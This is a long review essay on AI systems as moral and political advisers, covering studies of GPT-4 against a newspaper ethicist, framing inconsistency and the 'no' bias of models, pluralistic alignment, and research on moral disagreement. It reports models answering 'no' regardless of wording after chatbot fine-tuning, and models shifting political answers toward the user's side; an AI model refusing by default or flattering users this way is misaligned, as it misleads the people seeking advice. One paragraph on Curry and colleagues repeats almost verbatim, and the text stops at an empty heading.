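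Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, well within the margin of error (95 per cent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others saw both pieces side by side and chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent for the public, 51.3 per cent for the students and 55.5 per cent for the experts. Only 11 experts made this comparison, and neither the students' nor the experts' preference was statistically significant.

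In a later experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 per cent preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who saw both answers and were told who wrote each, 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3 per cent of those who were not told.

Danica Dillion and colleagues found a stronger result for GPT-4o in a 2024 preprint. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 online raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine it was wrongheaded to trust the average opinion of people who had thought casually about a problem over the judgment of someone who had thought about it at length.

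Marcus is right that these ratings don't show whose advice was correct. A reader may find an answer useful because it is clear and kind, or because it agrees with her. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments in which people learned a word-search game and did no better with advice from top scorers than from low scorers. The Ethicist result is somewhat harder to dismiss because the raters included business students and experts, who might have noticed poor reasoning, but they too were judging usefulness. The comparison shows that a 2023 model could write advice that people valued about as much as a professional's.

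### When the wording changes the verdict

Consistency is easier to check than correctness. If an adviser says yes to both "Should I stay?" and "Should I leave?", at least one answer is wrong, even if we don't know which. Models failed such checks from the start. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, it sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it when asked essentially the same question.

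The best-known evidence comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which reports four studies comparing people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The studies began with 285 Americans and 22 problems, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In 13 of the problems, a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. On the 13 moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule.

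On problems about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting. When it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, the models chose it an average of 99.25 per cent of the time.

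The researchers then reworded the dilemmas and tested them on 474 more people. The preference for inaction reappeared, along with a tendency to answer "no" however they phrased the question. They found both again with everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists a sample of 491 for this Reddit study. On these problems, changing whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. A user might be told "no" both when she asks whether to leave a meeting to help her roommate and when she asks whether to stay.

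The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version its developer had trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this training did not, nor did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. If this holds for other models, developers are creating these biases while trying to make their systems behave well. Maier concluded that training models on people's ratings of their answers isn't enough. This also weakens the Ethicist comparison, because raters can like each answer on its own even when the answers contradict each other.

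### Newer models

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models in January 2026, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They asked whether each model agreed that someone "should" do something, and then that the person "should not". The four smallest models disagreed with both statements about three-quarters of the time. Someone can coherently reject both if she thinks the act is permissible but not required, but human coders found only one such judgement among 198 responses. The large commercial models were mostly steadier, though agreement between models fell from 73 to 59 per cent when "should" became "should not".

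Two months later, Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four OpenAI models the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it will kill one. When he referred to the problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. Nine days earlier, the same version had answered yes 30 per cent of the time. When he described the situation in full, it answered yes every time. It also answered yes 99 per cent of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, but an act can be permissible without being what one should do. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more consistent, answering yes 86 to 100 per cent of the time across all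 the wordings.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest follow-up to the 2025 studies and covers 218 dilemmas and 13 models. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" means letting the deer suffer in the first version and letting it die in the second.

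| Model | "No" to both (%) | "Yes" to both (%) | Same outcome both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

If each dilemma has one right outcome, one of the two answers in every inconsistent pair is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have given the wrong answer at least 9 per cent of the time, and Gemma at least 28 per cent. The rates would probably be lower for everyday questions, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas that divide moral theories and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The only OpenAI models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024.

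The calculation also assumes that only the outcome matters morally. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, or that one should be slow to interfere with what others are doing. Someone with either view might decline both to order the deer's death and to prevent it, without contradicting herself. Calling her answers biased therefore takes a side in a moral dispute. The tendency to say "no" however the question is worded is harder to excuse, because no moral theory makes the right choice depend on whether it is expressed as "yes" or "no".

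Giving reasons can improve the verdict, but not every kind of reflection helps. Lee and colleagues tested several instructions on eight of the models. Without them, the models on average answered "no" to both versions of 30 per cent of the dilemmas. Asking them to think step by step reduced this to 14 per cent, and asking them to state a moral principle first reduced it to 21 per cent, though both instructions also produced more pairs of "yes" answers. When the models had to give an answer, argue against it and then answer again, the share of dilemmas with two "no" answers rose to 40 per cent. An adviser that states its principle first also gives Eleanor a principle she can apply to the mussels, provided the verdict follows from it. Elkins and Chun had people check some responses, and in 13 per cent of these the reasoning contradicted the verdict.

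## The case for declared and varied viewpoints

Someone who reads both The Guardian and The Daily Telegraph knows which way each paper leans on tax, allows for it and compares their accounts. Some philosophers and AI researchers think people should treat advisers the same way. Since every adviser has a viewpoint, they argue, each should declare it, and people should have several advisers to choose from. Nobody then has to establish in advance whose judgement is the most reliable, whereas an adviser who answers on the merits does.

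### Seeing from somewhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), the feminist theorist Donna Haraway attacked the idea that a scientist can see everything from no particular position, which she called the god trick. She argued that every eye and camera picks up some things and misses others. She recalled walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with poor colour vision and an excellent sense of smell. A dog and its owner each perceive only part of the street, but the street is real and either of them can be wrong about it.

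Haraway's complaint was also political. New Materialism's *Situated Knowledges* explains that the supposed view from nowhere hid the specific position of white heterosexual men and made everyone else's view look merely subjective.

Haraway rejected relativism. She wanted people to recognise that all claims to knowledge have a history, and also to keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She thought relativists make the same mistake as believers in the god trick, because a person could declare all views equally good only by surveying them from outside. *Situated Knowledges* therefore defends a view "from a body" and adds that "only the god trick is forbidden". Haraway would correct for a person's starting point by having her compare her view with that of someone in a different position, rather than by having her step back from it, as Nagel would.

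The philosopher Sandra Harding turned this into advice about method. *Donna Haraway's metatheory of science and religion* (1996) credits Harding's criticism with leading Haraway to rethink objectivity. Harding observed that researchers who check each other's work will catch the biases on which they differ but miss the ones they share. For example, anthropologists who all assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution could repeat each other's studies for decades without noticing the assumption. She proposed a stricter standard, strong objectivity, under which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence. She advised them to start from the lives of people with little power, who have more reason to notice what the powerful overlook.

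Harding accepted that different groups believe different things, but denied that all their beliefs are equally sound. A hospital manager who starts from a cleaner's working day may see that the rota is impossible, and can then check it. On normative questions there is often nothing comparable to check. An adviser who studies rent control from the tenants' side may learn much that landlords never see, but she still has to decide how much a landlord's property rights matter. Tenants also disagree with each other, and a conservative may see no reason to start with them.

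The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe has a different reason for wanting viewpoints in the open. She thinks some political conflicts have no rational solution, however well informed everyone is. In her view, every consensus excludes somebody, and people who call it neutral hide the exclusion. If the main parties all move to the centre, she argues, voters who feel excluded may turn to the far right. She prefers what she calls agonistic pluralism. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of democracy in which many ideological viewpoints compete and people embrace their political differences.

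Mouffe sets limits too. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. They must share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they may disagree about what it requires, so a party that would abolish elections does not qualify as an adversary. Her line between adversaries and enemies serves much the same purpose as Rawls's line between reasonable and unreasonable citizens, but she is more willing to admit that drawing it is a political act.

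### A model that claims to have no opinions

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) made an early case for declared viewpoints in AI. The company considered three ways to train its model, Claude, to talk to people of every persuasion. Claude could adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, which Anthropic rejected as "pandering and insincere". It could hold middle-of-the-road views, but these are still a single moral and political outlook. Or it could say it had no opinions, which Anthropic thought would mislead people, because a model picks up leanings in training whether or not its developer intends it. Training the model to deny these leanings would leave them in place and make it appear more objective than it is.

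Anthropic trained Claude 3 to be honest about the views it leaned towards, even when a user disagreed, and to stay open-minded about them. It had Claude rank its own replies against a list of character traits, then used the rankings in further training. Since January 2026, Anthropic's final authority on Claude's character has been *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026).

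The argument for declaring leanings is convincing when a model denies having any, but weaker when it declines to discuss them. A civil servant who won't say how she votes isn't claiming to have no political views. A model may also describe its leanings wrongly, since training shapes its descriptions of itself as well as its answers on issues such as rent control.

Fisher and colleagues warn that a model asked to analyse its own bias could amplify it, so they also look for ways to disclose bias from outside the model. They propose a "political nutrition label", like those on food, that would separate a model's economic leanings from its social ones and describe its training data and the people who developed and evaluated it. Each country and language would need its own label, because a model's leanings can differ between them. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should write the labels. They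 also cite evidence that a biased model can sway even people who know about its bias.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer could also offer several viewpoints within one system. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. Suppose people ask a model whether the government should cap rents, in a country where 60 per cent would say yes, 30 per cent no, and 10 per cent that it depends on the city.

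Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under this approach, the model gives every user the whole set of reasonable answers, so each would hear the case for a rent cap, the case against it and the case for letting each city decide. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. A user could ask for a socialist's view of the cap, and then for a free-market economist's. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. About six users in ten would hear that the government should cap rents, and three in ten that it shouldn't.

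Overton pluralism produces something close to a balanced answer, but it depends heavily on which answers count as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A belief with no evidence fails the first test, but if a third of the public holds it, it passes the second and the model has to include it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance and suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has, though they note that models do not do this well. Citing Haraway, they concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but think it can still be fairer than a single answer.

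Steerable pluralism comes closest to the case for declared viewpoints, because the user names the perspective and so knows which one the answer is meant to reflect. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. For example, a model that describes what "a Muslim" thinks about rent control is probably reducing the varied opinions of nearly two billion people to a single view.

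Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to try out a survey on a simulated public. It would work poorly for giving advice, because each user would get one answer, chosen more or less at random. It also needs a target population, and it is unclear whose opinions a system with users all over the world should mirror. But it does draw attention to differences of opinion that averages hide. If everyone in one town rates rent control 3 on a five-point scale, while half of another town rates it 1 and the other half 5, both towns average 3. A model that always answers 3 would represent nobody in the second town.

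Standard training pushes models towards uniform answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback treats differences between raters as noise around an average preference. If 60 per cent of raters prefer "yes" to the question about rents, a model trained to maximise their approval may say "yes" almost every time. Sorensen and colleagues report initial evidence that standard methods reduce distributional pluralism. Researchers have since tried to train for variety directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several reasonable views in one answer.

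### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

Developers in different countries may already be producing models with varied viewpoints without intending to. To test this, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. They tested each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supports. They chose people, mostly politicians and military figures, who were born after 1850, were still alive in 1920 or later, and had Wikipedia summaries in all six languages.

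They asked each model to describe each person, as an ordinary user might, instead of asking for its political opinions, because models' answers to direct questions vary with the wording. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how positively it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They also labelled each person with ideological tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and compared the average scores for each tag.

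The main dimension of difference ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably, with some exceptions.

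Models from the same country differed too. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen leaned more towards the United States and Europe than Baidu's did, perhaps because Baidu sells mainly to the domestic market.

The paper's title overstates the evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what the creators believe, and they say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. Language and region are hard to separate, since a Russian model that supports only Russian and English will have learned from a larger share of Russian text. The researchers also found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were ideologically similar to Grok, which is hard to explain by the politics of the companies' leaders. Each rating combines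 how a model writes with how it judges its own writing.

Buyl and colleagues take their results to support the philosophical claim that neutrality is itself culturally defined. But disagreement between models doesn't establish this, because models could disagree even if neutrality did not depend on culture. They compare models only with one another, so their results cannot show whether one model is closer to neutrality than the rest.

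Buyl and colleagues' practical argument doesn't depend on their philosophical one. If nobody can agree on what neutral means, a government that enforces neutrality gets to define it, and could use that power to suppress opinions it dislikes. They would prefer regulators to prevent monopolies and require developers to disclose design choices that may affect a model's ideology. They think Mouffe would regard the diversity they found as healthy. One of them, Tijl De Bie, compares AI with journalism in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). He says that no newspaper is free of values and that liberal democracies have responded by protecting freedom of the press. The comparison is a good one, but it also allows for a mixture of partisan and impartial sources. In Britain, newspapers may campaign for a party but broadcasters have to be impartial, and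 many people use both.

### Fragmentation

If every group has its own adviser, people may have no shared basis for argument. A tenant and a landlord who consult different systems might hear different accounts of what a rent cap would do, and each might regard the other's source as propaganda. Fisher and colleagues add that contradictory answers may confuse people, that too many viewpoints can overload them, and that an open market may include systems that spread misinformation.

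Supporters can reply that declaring her values does not entitle an adviser to make up her own facts. Haraway insisted on faithful accounts of the world, and the tenant's system and the landlord's should report the same findings about rents in cities that have capped them. The systems would differ in how much weight they give a tenant's security compared with an owner's freedom. The tenant and the landlord could then see which part of their dispute is about values. But this works only if people consult more than one system, and someone who is satisfied with the first answer has little reason to seek a second.

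### Flattery

People may prefer advisers who agree with them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, since the model steers towards a particular user's values. Fisher and colleagues call a similar arrangement "reflective neutrality", because each user gets her own slant rather than a single one imposed by the developer. They acknowledge that this may reinforce her biases.

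Models already do this without being asked. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* reports tests on Brazilian politics in which models were told that the user was on the left or on the right, and their answers moved towards the user's side. The paper concentrates on how far each model moved and puts little weight on where it started, because models had generated the opposing statements used in the tests and one side's may have been better written.

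A declared viewpoint is a partial remedy. If a system tells every user that it leans towards tenants, it has to lean the same way when a landlord asks, and anyone can catch it if it doesn't. The Brazilian models declared no viewpoint, and their answers shifted with the audience. Users can also request arguments both for and against, as one of the Brazilian researchers, quoted by Agência FAPESP, advises, though this amounts to asking for a balanced answer. Neither remedy helps someone who chooses an adviser because it agrees with her. Newspaper readers have always been free to flatter themselves in this way, but a newspaper prints the same leading article for all its readers.

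### Concentrated supply

A choice of advisers is of little use if they all give similar advice. The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes in more than 100 countries, to 25 leading models. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, nearly all of them gave progressive and secular answers, some more so than Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that on Swedish politics, only Grok differed clearly from the other chatbots.

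This result is compatible with the diversity that Buyl and colleagues found, because they measured how models differ from one another, while The Economist compared models with people in many countries. The models could disagree about Hong Kong politicians and still occupy a small part of the range of human opinion. A devout Nigerian might then have plenty of models to choose from but, unlike a secular Swede, find few that share her outlook.

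Supporters of variety reply that developers could widen the range. The exception in The Economist's test was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931. Its answers were considerably more conservative. Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage home-grown models, especially where the main language has little text online. Fisher and colleagues recommend policies that promote competition, but warn that badly designed rules could stifle it.

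Talkie shows that different training data can produce different values, but few people would want advice from a system trained on nothing written since 1930. Changing a modern model's politics through instructions seems to be harder. The social network Gab promotes its model Arya as Christian and conservative. When The Washington Post tested it, Arya used left-wing arguments 12 times as often as right-wing ones, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspertki ostrzegają przed sztuczną inteligencją. Chodzi o wpływ na poglądy*. Alina Landowska, an AI specialist at Kozminski University in Warsaw, told Rzeczpospolita that patterns in the training data may be stronger than the instructions a developer adds. A conservative who chose Arya for its declared viewpoint would often have received left-wing arguments from a model labelled conservative.

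## How widely and how deeply people disagree

The case for varied advisers assumes that people will keep disagreeing. If better information and clearer thinking would lead them to agree, an adviser could aim for the view they would all come to accept, and might call it neutral for that reason. Whether this could work depends more on why people disagree than on how many do.

### Deep disagreement

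Suppose two people disagree about eating chicken because one of them believes that chickens feel nothing. Reading the research on animal consciousness might change her mind and end the dispute. But if they agreed on every fact about chickens and disagreed only about whether an animal's death matters in itself, it would be much less clear what she could read to settle the disagreement.

In 1985 the American philosopher Robert Fogelin called some disputes of this kind deep disagreements. He pointed out that people who argue usually share many beliefs and agree on how to check a claim. In a deep disagreement they lack this common ground, so argument can't resolve it. Abortion was one of his examples. Opponents can accept the same biology, reason carefully and have no prejudices, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Each side's answer is part of a set of beliefs, perhaps about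 God, the soul and what makes a life valuable, and an argument that relies on one side's set gives the other side no reason to change its mind. Fogelin thought people might still change each other's minds, but through persuasion rather than reasons.

Andrew Lugg replied a year later that people can build common ground while they argue, even if they started with little. It is hard to tell who is right about a particular dispute, because a deep disagreement looks like a stubborn one until somebody finds an argument that resolves it. But researchers can measure how much moral opinions vary, what people share, and whether reasoning brings them closer to agreement.

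### Forty million decisions about a car

The largest study of variation in moral judgments, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Players chose the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group and their age, sex and social status. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

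Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so when visitors had to choose between the two, they spared the young about three times out of four. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

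Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consists of Latin America, France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern.

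These differences are easy to exaggerate. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the project's website for the preference for sparing more lives: 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. The website gives 0 to the country with the weakest preference of the 117 it ranks, and 1 to the country with the strongest, so Japan's score does not mean that Japanese visitors were indifferent to how many people died. If visitors from the lowest-ranked country had spared the larger group 70 per cent of the time, and visitors from the highest-ranked country 80 per cent, the two countries would still score 0 and 1.

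The visitors were also volunteers with internet access, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the visitors' choices as conclusive evidence of what a society wants. The game didn't let visitors say that the car should ignore a person's age or status. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in 2020, most chose it. The game therefore shows that people in different places weigh the same considerations differently when they have to choose, but not whether they would still do so after discussing the matter.

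### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers have had more time to discuss ethics than most people. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 of them to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The survey covered the three main theories of how to act: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one theory.

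| Question | Most common answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Which theory of how to act? | Virtue ethics 37.0, deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6 |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62.1, no 26.1 |
| May we eat animals and animal products? | Both 48.0, only products such as milk 26.5, neither 18.4 |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 81.7, no 13.1 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75.1, yes 17.7 |

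No theory had the exclusive support of more than a quarter of respondents. But philosophers who disagree about theory often agree about specific issues, and large majorities gave the same answers on abortion and capital punishment. Someone who hopes for convergence could take this as a sign that careful reasoners reach the same conclusions from different theories.

The respondents may also have started with similar views. More than half worked in the United States, two-thirds were atheists, and those who answered a question on politics preferred socialism to capitalism by 53 per cent to 30. The survey can't show whether they reached their views on abortion by reasoning or already held them. They split almost evenly on eating meat, where their politics give less guidance.

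Philosophers have not moved much closer to agreement over time. Among respondents who had also taken part in a 2009 survey, most net shifts in answers over the 11 years were under two percentage points. Some may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which a net figure would hide, but those changes would not amount to convergence either. When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70 per cent of philosophers said yes and 19 per cent said no. If the majority is right, two people could share all their information, make no mistakes in reasoning and still disagree.

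### Seven norms in 60 societies

Anthropologists have better evidence of common ground. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

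"Is It Good to Cooperate?" (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested whether people everywhere approve of seven behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting others' property. It examined 3,460 paragraphs about morality from accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's main cultural regions, and recorded whether each paragraph described any of the seven as good or bad. Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception was one ethnographer's finding that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs indicated that the Chuuk do value respect for property.

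The near-unanimity is impressive, but the method made positive results likely. Coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. Curry and colleagues also found some of the seven norms far more often than others, with respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies and fairness in only nine. They attribute part of this difference to a strict definition of fairness, which left out sharing in general, and to gaps in what ethnographers wrote down. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count morally relevant words, and again found most of the seven norms in most societies.

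Societies can share these norms and still disagree about how to rank and apply them. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the norms, though they had the impression that family came before group in some places and after it in others. The content of each norm also varies. For example, the researchers observed considerable variation in who could own what, including "land, movable property, each other". A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both believe in respecting property but disagree about whether a person can be property.

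The same is true of the questions people now bring to advisers. Both sides in the dispute over women's sport appeal to fairness. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree that parents should care for their children but disagree about whether a fetus is already a child in the relevant sense. None of the seven norms covers how people should treat chickens. In a comment printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom adds that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are hard to explain as rules for cooperation. An adviser could use the seven norms to tell someone to repay a debt, but could seldom use them to answer a contested question.

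### Whether reasoning helps

If reasoning leads people to the same conclusions, expert reasoners should at least judge a case the same way regardless of the order in which they see cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that philosophers did not. The study used pairs of familiar cases, such as the usual trolley problem (Switch) and a version in which one can save the five people only by pushing someone into the trolley's path (Push). People who see Push first tend to judge the two equally bad, while people who see Switch first tend to accept it and still condemn Push. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

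In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long to answer, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did so when it came second.

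Wording had an even larger effect than order. The researchers described a disaster that threatened hundreds of people, and offered a choice between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving all or none. When the options stated how many people would "die", 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when the same outcomes were described in terms of people "saved".

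It is less clear whether order also changes philosophers' principles. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first in the original study went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Only 46 per cent of those who saw Push first did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect again in the follow-up, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent.

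Horvath and Wiegmann's findings in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* are slightly more favourable to philosophers. They tested five kinds of framing and again found that philosophers were not immune. In a case about luring a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman, changing "saved" to "killed" significantly affected laypeople but not moral philosophers. They accept that this result might not hold after correcting for testing several cases at once.

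These experiments suggest that expertise alone won't produce agreement, but they don't show that philosophers disagree deeply. If two people differ about Switch only because one of them happened to think about Push first, their disagreement is shallow, even though neither can see its cause. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to reflect, and each participant was alone.

Deliberative polls give people more time to consider issues and a chance to discuss them with others. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Republican support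 for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. A control group who stayed at home did not show comparable changes.

Each party moved a long way towards the other on these proposals. But people mostly learned facts over the weekend, such as what a policy would cost, and nobody asked them to settle the status of a fetus. Deliberation also does not always narrow differences. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls in 2022 and found that the members of a small group did not regularly end up closer together.

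Deliberation may help people agree on what their dispute is about, even if they still disagree on the answer. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues reported that after deliberative polls, more participants ranked the options as if they lay along a single scale, for example from least to most public spending. That would help an adviser describe the dispute fairly, since all of the participants might recognise the description.

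### What follows from disagreement

Moral disagreement does not by itself show that no answer is right, though many people infer this. Informed people also disagreed for decades about whether continents move, and there was a right answer. The inference needs a further premise, such as that people would have converged on the right answers to moral questions by now if there were any. This premise seems too strong, since powerful people have often had reasons to keep the wrong answer in place, as slaveholders did.

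In 1977 the error theorist John Mackie offered a better premise, that people's ways of life explain their moral opinions better than any perception of moral truth does. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Moral Machine gives this some support, since visitors from countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. But a moral realist can reply that inequality has distorted those visitors' judgement, a reply that assumes there is a moral truth for them to get wrong. Learning a belief from the people around you also doesn't show that it is false, since that is how most people learned that the earth is round.

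The argument also risks undermining itself, because philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true. If disagreement among informed people showed that a question had no right answer, this question would have none, and nobody could correctly conclude that moral realism is false. A sceptic can avoid this problem by applying the argument only to moral claims, but then she needs a reason to treat them differently, such as Mackie's.

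Disagreement implies that no standpoint is neutral only if a neutral standpoint must be one that all informed people would come to accept. Defenders of a limited neutrality reject this premise because they think an adviser can be neutral between two people who will never agree about abortion. Disagreement undermines this kind of neutrality only if people also disagree about how an adviser should treat competing views, for example about whether a view deserves a hearing at all.

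Convergence would not be enough to make a standpoint neutral either. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) questions whether any way of combining people's preferences can show what is ethical, because preferences are facts about people and may rest on prejudice. Moral Machine visitors were more willing to spare executives than homeless people, and this preference would be no fairer if everyone shared it. People might also converge because of which experts the organisers chose, or because the most confident speakers wore the others down. A person who thinks abortion is wrong is also unlikely to accept an adviser as neutral if the adviser answers with the view she would supposedly hold if she were better informed.

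Better experiments could settle how deep a disagreement goes on particular questions. Researchers would need to recruit people from several cultures with opposed views on, say, the status of a fetus. They would measure both factual and moral beliefs, give people months rather than a weekend to discuss the question, and run many groups with different organisers and a different order of topics. If opinions converged as factual errors disappeared, and every group reached roughly the same view, the disagreement was probably shallow. If the groups converged on different answers, how the organisers ran the discussions probably mattered more than the arguments. If people agreed on the facts, could state each other's case accurately and still disagreed, Fogelin's description would fit them well, though Lugg could still say that nobody had yet thought of the right argument.

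## Gender questions, where the words themselves are disputed

Two people cannot state each other's case accurately if they disagree about what its words mean. One user may ask an AI system whether trans women should play women's sport, and another may ask whether men should, with the same athlete in mind. If the system repeats a user's wording, it seems to accept part of an answer, but if it changes the wording, it corrects that user. Whether it can avoid both depends on what people mean by "woman" and on how much the other words in the question imply.

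### Three accounts of "woman"

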